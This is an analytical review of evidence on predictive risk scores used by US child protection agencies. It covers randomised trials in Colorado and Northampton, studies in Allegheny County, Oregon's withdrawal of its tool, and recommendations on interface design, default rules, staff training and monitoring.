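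The top right is harder to settle, because nobody knows how much an investigation helps. Grimon and Mills tried assumed benefits from zero to four standard deviations. Teams with the score did better than the rule for any benefit below one standard deviation, and about as well above that. A benefit as large as one standard deviation is unlikely, since even the gap between children in foster care and the rest was less than half that size.

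The rule gains so little partly because many of the children it would add never went to hospital. Their index is already as low as it can be, so an investigation can't lower it, although it might help them in ways that hospital records don't show.

Grimon and Mills claim that teams using the score do better than either teams or the score alone. The evidence is stronger for the comparison with teams alone, which comes from a randomised trial. The comparison with the score alone depends on assumptions, and the advantage is not statistically significant. This comparison also applies only to this score, which leaves out the current allegation. A model that could use the caller's account might do better by itself.

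Estimating who would be investigated requires far fewer assumptions, because the ranking alone determines whom the rule picks. The rule would have selected significantly more Hispanic children and children from low-income families for investigation than teams did without the score. The best-case estimates don't suggest that these extra investigations would have reduced harm.

Grimon and Mills also considered a milder rule that would require an investigation whenever a score reached 20. Such a rule might have helped considerably when teams could not see the score, because the children in this group whom they chose not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the index for such children was 0.44 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.07), even though teams investigated about as many children in the group. Teams seem to have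 become better at recognising which high-scoring children they could safely decide not to investigate.

Once teams had the score, compulsory investigations offered little extra benefit. They would have raised the investigation rate from about 30% to 36%, giving the agency a fifth more investigations to carry out and subjecting many more families to them. Compulsory investigations might help more at an agency whose staff ignore the score, since its uninvestigated high-scoring children could be in as much danger as those in Colorado whose scores were hidden.

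### How often people and AI do better together

Most experiments outside child protection have not found that people and AI together do better than either alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people using AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23).

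The average hides a large difference that depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54, presumably because people overrode good advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the losses came in decision tasks, while combinations did well at creating content, and that studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

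The same three researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Its October 2026 results combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the comparisons measured the AI's performance alone, so the rest can't show whether people with AI outperform both.

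Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. That resembles Colorado, where the score covered the family's past and the team considered the new allegation. However, Vaccaro and colleagues didn't design the comparison to show cause and effect, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Their new analysis also covers only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models. That would rule out every risk score these agencies use, so the 2024 results are the closer match.

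Grimon and Mills consider their trial consistent with the 2024 results because their workers had information that the model lacked. That may well be why the trial succeeded, but the trial can't confirm it. The gain of 0.46 applies where people alone outperform the AI, and nobody knows whether Colorado's teams would have outperformed the score. The best-case estimate can't show whether they would have, because it assumes that the score would do at least as well as the teams.

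## What other trials and comparisons found

The main results of the Colorado hospital trial are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it matters whether other studies found similar results. Researchers have run two more randomised trials, one in Pennsylvania and one in another Colorado county. Other researchers have compared morning with afternoon decisions, or decisions before and after a tool's launch. The findings differ on which decisions a score changes, and some studies define success so differently that the same change would count as good in one county and bad in another.

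### Supervisors in Northampton County

Baron and colleagues ran a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors received the score with the standard case records and used it to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny, so the setting resembles that of the Los Angeles flag more than a Colorado screening meeting.

Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for lower-risk children. It also reduced later maltreatment reports. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. The *Journal of the European Economic Association* has asked for a revised version of the paper, according to Baron's website.

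The placements could partly explain the fall in later reports. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk children would be reported again if they stayed at home. If the score leads to ten more of the 100 entering care, and nobody reports those ten again, reports will fall by about four even if the children still at home are in as much danger as before. The ten may well be safer in care, but the fall in reports wouldn't be separate evidence of that. In the Los Angeles pilot, new reports fell without a rise in removals, so this explanation doesn't fit there.

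The finding on race is reassuring, but a trial of this size could miss a fairly large change. Suppose half the referrals came with a score, a quarter concerned minority children, and the outcome happened to 20% of children in every group. The gap between minority children and others would then have to widen by about five percentage points for the change to be statistically significant.

### Morning and afternoon sessions

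Haim and Vaithianathan used a technical limitation in the western county they studied. After the county launched its tool on 16 December 2021, screening teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones.

Haim and Vaithianathan's data come from a different county than the hospital trial, which took place in Larimer County according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). At least 17% of the children in their data were Black, compared with about 4% in the Larimer trial, and their county launched its tool after that trial had been running for more than a year. The two studies therefore observed different families and staff, although their models are very similar.

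Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some other families from formal investigation to the informal assessment track. They found no increase in investigations at higher scores, and the effects faded after the early months.

The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. Only 12,243 of its roughly 130,000 records can be used to compare morning with afternoon sessions. A team makes one decision per report, and the full dataset has about 3.5 records per report, so the comparison probably involves only about 3,500 decisions.

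The paper describes its method as difference-in-differences. This would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, which requires knowing which sessions before the launch were in the morning and which were in the afternoon. But Haim and Vaithianathan acknowledge as a limitation that unreliable timestamps made this comparison impossible. They could only compare mornings with afternoons after the launch, or reports where teams used the score with reports where they didn't.

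Those groups may have differed for other reasons. Teams screened in 48% of children in the morning and 37% in the afternoon, the opposite of what one would expect if the score mainly reduced investigations. The average score was 11 in both sessions, but the score leaves out the current allegation, so the morning reports may have been more serious.

Whether teams screened in more children with or without the score also depends on which records are included. Across all 12,243 records, teams screened in 46% of children when they used the score and 39% when they didn't. In the 6,845 records used in the main regressions, they screened in about 45% with the score and 52% without it.

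Haim and Vaithianathan then adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the details of the report. Using the score was associated with a screen-in rate about nine percentage points lower in the low and medium risk bands, but only two points lower in the very low band. The shift towards informal assessment disappeared after the adjustments. For children in the low band, the rate of formal investigation was 16 points lower before adjustment, and the rate of informal assessment was two points higher. With all the adjustments, the formal rate was only one point lower and the informal rate was eight points lower.

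Later outcomes are also inconsistent. In one analysis, children were about three percentage points less likely to be reported again within two years when the team had used the score, but in another, with a different sample, they were five points more likely. Removals within 75 days were nearly three times as common when teams used the score (0.36% against 0.13%), but only about 16 and 10 children were removed.

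Another analysis avoids the problem with session times. Haim and Vaithianathan compared children who had similar predicted risks but fell on either side of a boundary between the coloured risk bands shown beside the score. Crossing from orange ("high") to red ("very high") made both screening in and formal investigation more likely. Most other boundaries had no effect, and children just inside the "low" band were unexpectedly less likely to be screened in than those just below it. With four boundaries and two outcomes, one or two chance results would not be surprising. The findings are weak evidence that staff treated red as a recommendation, although the county had deliberately attached no recommendation to any colour.

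### The Douglas County trial

The year-long randomised trial in Douglas County began in February 2019, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a web page from the Centre for Social Data Analytics, the research centre that developed the tool. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who evaluated the trial, also worked on the study of recorded meetings.

Eiermann and colleagues report that teams in the trial with access to scores were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports, and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They describe this as suggestive evidence that staff are averse to risk, perhaps because they worry more about missing a child in danger than about investigating needlessly.

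Fitzpatrick and her colleagues also estimated that the tool reduced the time spent on each report by about 5%, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services. That is about 36 seconds of a typical 12-minute discussion. The reduction is a little surprising, since opening a score adds a step. Perhaps teams finish sooner when the score matches their own judgment.

Small effects like these are hard to measure in one suburban county. In the recorded meetings, a score changed the outcome of only two reports. If about half of the 207 reports had a score, that is roughly two changes per 100 scored reports. If both changes were towards investigating, and teams without scores investigate 40% of reports, a trial would need about 9,400 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is probably far more than Douglas County receives in a year, so a weak result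 from this trial can't rule out a change of that size.

### Before and after the launch in Allegheny County

Allegheny County had no risk assessment tool for call screening before August 2016. Screeners could search the county's records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. During that period, staff screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

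The county hired two Stanford researchers, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, to evaluate the first version of its tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they counted a decision to screen in as accurate if the investigation led to further action, and a decision to screen out as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. They mainly used an interrupted time series, which compares results after the launch with a projection of the earlier trend.

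Accuracy rose for children whom staff screened in, though part of the early gain faded. It may have fallen slightly for those screened out. Investigators never saw the score, so they could not have opened more cases just because a score was high. But an interrupted time series can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes around the same time, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that this design is less robust than a randomised trial.

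A 2023 evaluation by the same two researchers found that the agency's rate of opening cases fell by 20% for discretionary reports after the launch. The rate fell by a similar proportion for reports of abuse, which staff must investigate whatever the score. The tool could not have caused the second fall, so it may not have caused the first. An early draft of another study of the county found that cases became more common among investigated families. The county calls the evidence on case openings inconclusive and says the results may depend on the period and method researchers choose.

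### The gap between Black and white families

That other study has since appeared in a journal. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, examined 79,725 discretionary reports to Allegheny County from January 2010 to September 2019. They calculated the tool's effect on the racial gap as

(change for Black children) − (change for white children)

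where each change is the screening rate after the launch minus the rate before it. The method assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same.

Before the launch, staff screened in reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. After the launch, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with similar scores and details, the gap narrowed from 6.4 points to 3.3.

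The gap changed most among reports scoring 18 to 20, where it narrowed by six points, or about 65%. Most of these reports trigger the county's default to investigate, and the screener sees a notice instead of a numeric score.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked at the racial gap in removals within three months. For this outcome, they could use the abuse reports that staff must investigate as a comparison group and subtract any change in the gap among those reports. After this adjustment, the gap fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 48% of its earlier size, though the data are compatible with anything from a 3.5-point reduction to almost no change. The county's 2024 review gives larger reductions, 83% for high-risk screening and 73% for removals, but these figures come from the 2023 draft.

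These results and the finding that Allegheny staff reduced the disparity in the score's recommendations can both hold, because the baselines differ. That study compared staff using the score with the score alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff who had no score. Staff with a score could have a smaller disparity than either the score alone or staff without one, particularly if a default rule corrects uneven decisions at the top of the scale and staff use their own judgement elsewhere.

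A racial gap can narrow because staff investigate fewer Black families or more white ones. NCCPR (2019) accepted that the 2019 evaluation showed a smaller gap in opening cases but strongly objected to how it had narrowed. The newer study suggests that it narrowed partly because white families received more scrutiny, since investigations of them increased mainly at the highest scores. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the children in those families needed help.

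Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to answer this by counting two kinds of mistake. They treated a report as missed if staff screened it out and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 15 to about 12 per 1,000 reports for white children and from 30 to 27 for Black children. They emphasise that this is a 22% fall for white children and an 11% fall for Black children, but that the reduction in missed cases is almost the same for both groups, at about three per 1,000 reports.

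One measure of needless investigations was the rate of investigations that confirmed no allegation, which fell from 217 to 178 per 1,000 reports for white children and from 248 to 202 for Black children. So both kinds of mistake became less common in both groups, which is better than only narrowing the gap between them.

Other changes in the county could still explain some of this. Among the abuse reports that staff must investigate, the share with no confirmed allegation rose from 79% to 88% for white children and from 76% to 87% for Black children. No tool affected those decisions, yet the changes were larger than the improvements among discretionary reports. They were also in the opposite direction, so a countywide trend can't easily explain the improvements, but confirmation rates vary too much to attribute every change to the tool. Missed cases have no comparison group because staff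 can't screen out abuse reports.

### The results together

In a 2024 study, Martin Eiermann analyzed aggregate data from 121 US counties. Haim and Vaithianathan report that he found no clear reduction in later maltreatment assessments where agencies used predictive models during investigations. Racial gaps narrowed, but interventions in low-income families may have increased. County totals can cover many more places than a trial, but they can't show whether a particular supervisor saw a score or acted on it.

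| Study | Who saw the score, and when | Comparison | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northampton trial | Supervisors deciding which cases needed scrutiny | Random assignment, 4,752 referrals | More placements and services at the highest scores; fewer later reports; no sign of wider racial gaps |
| Western county | Screening teams, during discussion | Morning and afternoon sessions, 12,243 child records | Perhaps fewer low-risk investigations at first; little effect at higher scores |
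| Douglas County trial | Screening teams, after a preliminary decision | Random assignment of teams | Slightly more high-risk investigations; about 5% less time per report |
| Allegheny, 2019 evaluation | Call screeners and supervisors | Trends before and after launch | More accurate decisions to screen in, partly fading; perhaps slightly less accurate decisions to screen out |
| Allegheny, 2023 evaluation | Call screeners and supervisors | Before and after, with mandatory investigations as a check | Case openings fell 20%, but fell similarly where the score had no role |
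| Allegheny, racial gaps | Call screeners and supervisors | Black and white children before and after, 79,725 reports | Screening gap down 31%; removal gap down about 48% |
| 121 counties | Staff, during investigations | Aggregate county data | No clear fall in later assessments; smaller racial gaps; possibly more intervention in low-income families |

### Why the results differ

A score most directly affects the decision made by the person who sees it. Screening teams decide whether a caseworker should visit, so a score shown to them can affect placements only by changing which families the agency investigates. The Northampton supervisors saw the score when the agency was already considering how closely to examine a case, which could lead to services or placement. So it is not surprising that placements changed in Northampton but not measurably in Larimer County.

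Default rules may explain why some effects last. In the western county, teams used the tool more often over time, but its effects faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff had learned what they could from the score, or had learned to disregard it, or that the model had become less accurate after the pandemic. In Allegheny County, the overall racial gap in screening fell sharply in the launch year and then partly returned. The reduction lasted among the highest-scoring reports, most of which have an investigation preselected. A rule that requires approval for every departure can keep working after staff lose interest in the score, so a lasting effect shows that they followed the rule but doesn't establish that the score persuaded them.

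Team decisions may also weaken a score's influence, because a team member who changes their mind has to persuade colleagues, while a supervisor working alone can act on the score. This fits the small effects in Douglas County, but the counties also differed in their tools, their families and the order in which staff saw the evidence. None of these studies varied only the number of people deciding.

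The choice of outcome can decide whether a study finds any benefit. In Larimer County, Grimon and Mills found a benefit only because they had hospital records. Studies elsewhere with weak results might therefore have missed some protection for children, or there might have been none. In Douglas County, for example, screening changed only slightly, but that doesn't show whether teams there chose better among families with similar scores, which is how the score seems to have helped in Larimer.

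More intervention is also a poor measure of success by itself. Northampton's extra placements may have made children safer, or harmed them by removing them when services at home would have been enough. The fall in missed cases in Allegheny County depends on a similar judgement, that a later placement proves staff should have investigated the earlier report. Each study describes a closer match between decisions and predicted risks as better targeting, but the scores predict placement, so a closer match may partly mean that agencies repeat past removal decisions more consistently.

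Some of the evidence comes from people who helped build the tools. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) lists Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein as co-authors of its development report, and the two wrote the study of racial gaps in that county with a third researcher. Both also helped develop the Douglas County tool, and Vaithianathan co-wrote the comparison of morning and afternoon sessions. The researchers who evaluated the Douglas trial had no part in building its tool. The three researchers who reported the Northampton trial do not appear among the Allegheny tool's developers. Grimon and Mills thank Vaithianathan and her research centre for their support in Larimer County.

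Developers have a professional interest in good results, but not all their papers are favourable. Haim and Vaithianathan report small effects that faded. On race, the Stanford evaluators and the developers used different methods and reached similar conclusions. Of their two evaluations, the one from 2023 found a 32% reduction in Allegheny's screening gap. Both teams used the same county's records, so their agreement makes an error of method less likely but doesn't show that the result would hold in another county.

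## Designing the tool and the work routine around it

None of the three randomised trials of risk scores compared two designs of the same tool. The Colorado hospital trial came closest, but its researchers had to drop their plan to show some teams an explanation of the score. Agencies therefore have to base their design choices on differences between counties, problems elsewhere and what workers ask for. Some of these choices have decent evidence behind them, but others are little more than sensible guesses.

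### Whether to deploy at all

Mathematica's article *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) advises agencies to begin with the decision they want to improve, whereas they often begin by asking what model they can build. Mathematica is a research company that sells predictive analytics work, but the advice is sound. A flag may help if supervisors learn too late which investigations are going badly, but it will help much less if they already know and have nothing to offer the family, as happened in parts of Illinois.

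The case for deploying a risk score depends mainly on the Colorado hospital trial, in which children seem to have come to less harm when screening teams had a score. Northampton and Los Angeles provide weaker support. However, Rapid Safety Feedback had no measurable effect on severe maltreatment statewide. A score can probably protect some children in a well-staffed agency, but an agency can't assume that its own score will do so.

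Opponents also argue that the records behind a score measure contact with public services as much as danger to children. A parent who sees a therapist at a public clinic may leave a record that the model can use, while a parent who pays privately leaves none. Disabled parents are especially exposed because many depend on public services, and leaving disability out of the model doesn't remove the records of those services. *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) quotes an Allegheny call screener with a similar worry, who said that a parent's mental health care shouldn't necessarily count against the family.

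Families and civil liberties groups also distrust the secrecy. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) cites workshops with families, frontline staff and specialists that found such tools increased distrust and perpetuated bias. A family that never learns of its score can't correct the records behind it, which is why the New York Civil Liberties Union wants families to have a legal right to be notified and to bring a challenge.

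Agencies reply that staff make the decisions. When researchers reported that Allegheny's tool would have sent a disproportionate number of Black children for investigation, county officials called the research "hypothetical" and pointed out that workers can always override the score (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). The county can also point out that the racial gap in screening narrowed after the tool's launch, which is a good answer to the fear that staff with a score will treat Black families worse than staff without one. The narrower gap doesn't answer the complaint about disability, and a worker's right to override the score does little to reassure parents who can't see what the worker saw.

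Much of the disagreement is about whether an agency may investigate a family because it resembles other families. The objection to doing so is strongest when a high score alone can start an investigation. It is weaker when the score helps a team judge a report it has to read anyway, and weaker still when a flag leads the agency to assign a better supervisor to an existing investigation. An agency that takes the objection seriously could therefore start by using flags to assign supervisors, though even then closer attention may feel to the family like closer surveillance.

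### Why Oregon withdrew its tool

Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening tool in December 2018. It modelled the tool on Allegheny's but tried to avoid two of the main criticisms of that tool. Oregon's version used only child welfare records, and its developers added a "fairness correction" to reduce racial and ethnic differences in how often the model misjudged risk. Each child received two scores from 1 to 4, one for the chance of being in another investigated report within two years and one for the chance of placement, according to Oregon Department of Human Services' *Safety at Screening Research Brief*.

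Eleven screeners tried the tool first. The state then merged its local hotlines into one in Portland, which hired about 70% of its staff from outside child welfare and taught them to use the tool. The department expected fewer investigations of low-scoring children, more of high-scoring ones and a smaller racial disparity in placements by December 2019. It acknowledged that making so many changes at once might make it hard to identify the effect of any one of them.

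In May 2022, weeks after the Associated Press published its investigation of the Allegheny tool, Oregon's deputy child welfare director told staff by email that the hotline would stop using the scores at the end of June. She referred to "extensive analysis" and the aim of reducing disparities. A spokesman told Ho and Burke that the state was dropping the tool because it couldn't work with the new screening process, but he declined to give further details or say which disparities had influenced the decision.

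Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had questioned the department about racial bias, welcomed the withdrawal and objected to leaving such decisions to "untested algorithms". Lia Holland of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Public News Service (2022) that governments must understand the effects of their actions. Oregon had given outsiders little way to judge those effects. MuckRock's *Oregon Safety at Screening aggregate data* reproduces a later public records request for average scores by race, gender and disability.

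The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence either way on whether the tool widened disparities. Oregon replaced it with Structured Decision Making, the checklist system common elsewhere, so it did not return to unaided judgement. If Oregon had withheld the scores in some offices or sessions from the start, it could have answered its critics with results. An agency should also decide before the launch which results would make it stop using the tool.

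### What to predict

A tool may predict a different kind of risk from the one workers assess. Kawakami and colleagues asked five Allegheny workers about this, and all five thought their tool did. Two said they consider a child's safety over the coming days to months. The researchers recommend deciding with workers what the tool should predict, and they doubt that a better screen will achieve much while the tool's target differs from what workers assess.

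The Colorado results are still a reason to keep a long-run target, because the score seems to have helped teams even though it didn't use the current allegation. A model that predicted what workers already judge well would probably add less.

Saxena and colleagues recommend a different target, outcomes that reflect a family's strengths. They spent eight months at a Midwestern agency serving about 900 families, attended 55 meetings and studied four algorithms in daily use. They also found that both caseworkers and managers need to trust a tool's target. Predicting strengths is attractive for planning services but harder to apply to screening, where the legal question is about danger and the databases contain little about what a family does well.

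A screening tool can still predict foster care placement if the agency checks the scores against hospital records and labels them "foster care" on the screen instead of "risk" or "harm". For a supervision flag, developers could count only placements that follow a later report, since those are the ones better supervision is most likely to prevent. But these placements are rarer, so more of the flags would be wrong.

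### Whether to show a score, a probability or a flag

A graded score suits a screening team, which weighs one report at a time. A supervisor with many open investigations mainly needs to know where to look first, so a flag is more suitable there, with its cut-off set to match the number of families staff can give real attention to.

Staff can misread a graded score, as they did in Douglas County. One remedy is to show the percentage first, as a count. For a score of 15 in the Colorado trial county, the screen could read, "Of 100 children with records like these, 14 entered foster care within two years." For a score of 20, the number would be 48. This shows staff what the score predicts and that it usually doesn't happen. The main argument against it is that percentages alarmed caseworkers in Illinois, but those percentages were badly wrong as estimates of death or injury.

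Oregon's four levels avoid false precision but hide differences that matter. If the Colorado trial county divided its scale into four equal parts, scores of 16 to 20 would all become a 4, which would cover predicted chances from somewhere above 14% to 48%.

### Whether to stress the highest-scoring child

When a report names several children, the screen can display the highest score most prominently, as it does in the Colorado trial county. This is because a caseworker visits a household, and one child in danger is enough to justify the visit.

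If a family is given the score of its highest-scoring child, large families will tend to score higher by arithmetic alone. Suppose 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, the chance that at least one of four siblings scored that high would be 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 48%. Siblings share much of their history, so the true figure lies between 15% and 48%. This isn't an error, because a larger family really is more likely to have some child enter care. But a team can read one child's score as a description of the whole family, or of a different child. For example, a family might score 19 because of a teenager with several past placements when the caller was worried about a baby.

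Listing every child's score with equal prominence, and marking the children the allegation concerns, would avoid this with almost no extra effort. But a team scanning four scores in a hurry might then overlook the one that matters.

### What Allegheny workers wanted the screen to explain

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors during two visits to Allegheny County within two weeks. They came to the first visit with three ideas for changing the tool and developed seven more after watching people work. Seven of the ten ideas included a screen sketch, and many used examples that were invented or adapted from real cases. Not every worker had time to discuss every idea.

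| Idea | Workers' response |
|---|---|
| List what the score used and what it could not use | 6 of 8 found it helpful |
| Point out factors the worker may have overlooked | 6 of 7 found it at least somewhat helpful |
| Compare what the worker and the tool mean by "risk" | All 5 thought the meanings differed |
| Let workers put questions to the tool | 4 suggested questions, such as where the data came from |
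| Let workers remove or add information and recalculate the score | All 8 expected it to help |
| Draw a curve showing the range of possible scores | Mixed |
| Warn that a case is unusual and give reasons | Better received than the curve |
| Show what happened in similar past cases | 6 of 9 thought it at least somewhat useful |
| Give workers private feedback on their own decisions | 4 of 6 expected it to be at least somewhat helpful |
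| Judge decisions by later placements and reports | 3 suggested improvements |

A standard explanation of a model's score lists the inputs that raised or lowered it, sometimes with their weights. Workers wanted this list, but it left out the details they needed most. When shown a factor about a mother's earlier reports, one screener responded, "This is the mother's fourth referral. What is in the report?" Four referrals could describe four separate injuries, or repeated complaints from neighbours about the same children playing outside, so the worker has to open the reports to find out whether the count matters.

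Workers also knew things about the people behind the records. County procedure required them to include relatives who had died or had no part in the child's life. A supervisor wondered how to allow for a father who went to jail ten years ago and had since rebuilt his life. This explains workers' enthusiasm for removing information and recalculating the score, which they saw as a way to put their own knowledge into it. The researchers had partly meant it as a way to learn how the model works.

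An adjusted score is hard to interpret, though. The developers fitted the model to records that included absent fathers and distant relatives, so its measured accuracy doesn't show how accurate a score is after a worker has removed some of them. A worker who wants to close a report could also delete information that keeps the score high. The workers anticipated this and proposed that supervisors see both scores and a written reason for the change. If the agency stored both scores, it could check after a year or two which had predicted better. Until then, the original should remain the official score.

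Workers were less receptive to the ideas about uncertainty. Some said they would read only the peak of the curve, and one expected it to be confusing. A warning about missing information made more sense to them. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural health diagnoses who had been treated in another county. The tool gave a low score because it had no record of the treatment, but staff had to screen the report in anyway.

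One supervisor responded to the idea of showing similar cases by asking, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." What happened to comparable families is useful evidence, so the objection goes too far if taken literally as a rejection of all statistical prediction. But it is reasonable when the similar cases are chosen from a database that contains little information about the allegation. Other workers thought past outcomes would help them justify a recommendation to colleagues, a use that designers of explanations often overlook.

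Workers also disagreed about receiving feedback on their own decisions. Some hoped to learn from their mistakes, while others feared that managers would use it against them. One supervisor proposed counting only placements and new reports within 90 days, because a later placement may follow an event that no screener could have foreseen, such as a mother's death.

In these interviews, experienced staff in one county said what they would like, but nobody built the screens or tested whether decisions improved. Kawakami and colleagues also point to experiments in other fields in which explanations made people more likely to follow a mistaken output. The safest additions send workers back to the evidence: a list of what the score leaves out, a warning about missing records and a link from each factor to the reports behind it.

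### When to show the score

Teams in Douglas County saw the score late and rarely changed their minds, while teams in the Colorado trial county saw it early. This is weak evidence for showing the score early, because the counties differed in many other ways. The argument for waiting is that staff who have already formed a view can test the score against it, as Allegheny screeners did when their software was wrong.

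As a compromise, each member could read the report and history, privately note "investigate", "close" or "unsure", and then see the score before anyone speaks. Nobody would have to defend a decision the team had already announced, and the agency could use the notes to count how often members change their minds after seeing the score. Some people will still stick to what they wrote. An agency that is unsure which order works better could randomly assign sessions to one or the other for a few months, which would be a stronger version of Douglas County's four-week test.

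### Whether to set a default

A default to investigate has lasting influence, but Allegheny's also appears to have led staff to conduct some needless investigations. The Colorado estimates suggest that compulsory investigations add little once teams have the score. Allegheny workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often, which can make a default nearly compulsory.

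A milder rule is to require a second reading. Before a team closes a report with a very high score, a supervisor who wasn't in the meeting reads the narrative and either agrees or asks for more information. This keeps the protection against overlooking a dangerous case without making an investigation automatic. Teams could still lean towards investigating to avoid the extra step, so the agency should watch whether screen-ins rise just above the cut-off.

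### What a flag must trigger, and who pays for the time

Los Angeles gave supervisors a list of optional practices, and in the early months one of the three pilot offices changed nothing. A short required step would be more reliable. The supervisor and caseworker could read the family's full record together before the first visit, or within two working days if the visit can't wait, and write down one question that earlier investigations left open. Any further steps should depend on what they find. The flag should never count as a reason to remove a child.

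Some managers will object that a compulsory meeting becomes a formality, and they may be right in offices that already consult often. Requiring a record of the open question makes it easier to spot meetings with no real discussion.

If Los Angeles flags 2,300 investigations a year and each needs two one-hour meetings between a supervisor and a caseworker, the meetings will take 9,200 hours of staff time a year, or more than five full-time posts. Unless the county adds posts, staff will have about 20 minutes less for each of the other 27,700 investigations. That may be worthwhile, but the county should decide it deliberately. Mathematica lists supervisors' capacity to respond among the things an agency should check in a pilot before expanding it.

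Caseworkers also need credit for the work. An agency could count a flagged investigation as one and a half cases when it assigns new families. Reviewing a low-scoring report should earn the same credit whether staff close the report or keep it open, so that nobody gains by recommending one or the other.

### Training people on what the model cannot see

Workers who know little about a model guess which inputs it uses, as the Douglas County recordings showed. But Allegheny County withheld details from staff for fear that they would manipulate the inputs. That fear is reasonable where workers type in the data, but much less so where software collects everything from existing records. In that setting, an agency should give its staff the list of inputs.

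A useful training session would cover whether the local model includes the current allegation, how far back its records go, which counties and services it covers, and whether it counts relatives who live elsewhere. Trainees could then work through old reports with known outcomes. For each one, they would say what the score had missed and whether that made the child safer or less safe than the score suggested. Some reports should be ones where the worker's usual reason for overriding the score turned out to be wrong. Nobody has shown that such training improves decisions, but it addresses mistakes that researchers have seen people make.

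Staff turnover makes a single training session at launch useless within a few years. Oregon gave screeners access to the scores only after they had completed training, a rule other agencies could easily copy.

### A monitoring sheet

An agency can calculate most of the following measures from its own case system. Each needs a comparison figure from before the launch or from offices without the tool.

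| Measure | How to calculate it | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | Recalculate a sample each week and compare it with what staff saw | Any difference nobody can explain |
| Consultation rate | Flagged investigations with the required meeting on time ÷ all flagged investigations | A low rate, or the same rate as for unflagged families |
| Changed views | Decisions that differ from the private notes ÷ all decisions with a score | Almost none, or nearly always towards the score |
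| Overrides by score band | Reports closed in each high band, and investigated in each low band, as a share of that band | A sudden change, or wide variation between teams |
| Outcomes after overrides | Later injuries, placements and reports among closed high-scoring families, against other families with the same score | Outcomes no better than those of the others |
| Race and disability | All the measures above for each group, within the same score band | A gap that the details of the reports don't explain |
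| Worker experience | Overrides and their outcomes for staff hired before and after the launch | Newer staff whose overrides turn out worse |
| Time taken from unflagged families | Change in supervisor contacts and days to first visit for unflagged families, minus the same change in offices without flags | Fewer contacts or later visits |

The row on correct scores comes first because Allegheny's software showed wrong scores for more than two years. The row on outcomes is the hardest to interpret, because placements depend partly on whether anyone visits the family. Hospital records would help with interpreting it, as would a monthly audit in which experienced staff reread a random sample of overrides without seeing the score or the original decision.

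Comparing average scores by race or disability, as in the Oregon records request, is a reasonable first look but can't show whether a difference is unfair. To judge that, the agency has to know what later happened to children in each group who had the same score. It also has to record parents' disabilities reliably, in a field the model can't use.

Anyone who checks the sheet too often will be drawing conclusions from too few cases. If staff closed 20 of 50 high-scoring reports involving disabled parents, the override rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. It might take a year's figures, rather than a month's, to give an informative rate.

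### What the 2026 federal grants require

ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), the official notice for the $6 million programme, required applicants to explain how they would combine predictions with professional judgement and oversight. Applicants also had to plan how to recalibrate the model by re-examining its weights, and how to set and review risk thresholds, with opportunities for "clinical overrides". The notice doesn't define a clinical override or require agencies to study what happens after one.

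The requirements on evaluation are looser. Applicants had to explain how they would measure activities and outcomes and use the results to improve the project, and grant recipients report on performance twice a year. But the notice doesn't require a comparison group, and without one an agency can't separate the tool's effect from everything else that changes over three years. Reviewers could award 10 of 120 points for the evaluation plan, compared with 40 for organisational capacity. The bonus for joining or intending to join A Home for Every Child, a federal campaign to increase the number of foster homes relative to children in care, was also worth 10.

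The rules also complicate monitoring by race and disability. To the extent the law permits, recipients may not spend grant money on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility activities, including research. Yet the same notice gives credit for experience with "ethical and equity considerations" and lists bias mitigation among the relevant skills. A routine check for unequal error rates may well be allowed, but a cautious agency could drop it. Agencies should get a written answer from ACF or pay for the check themselves.

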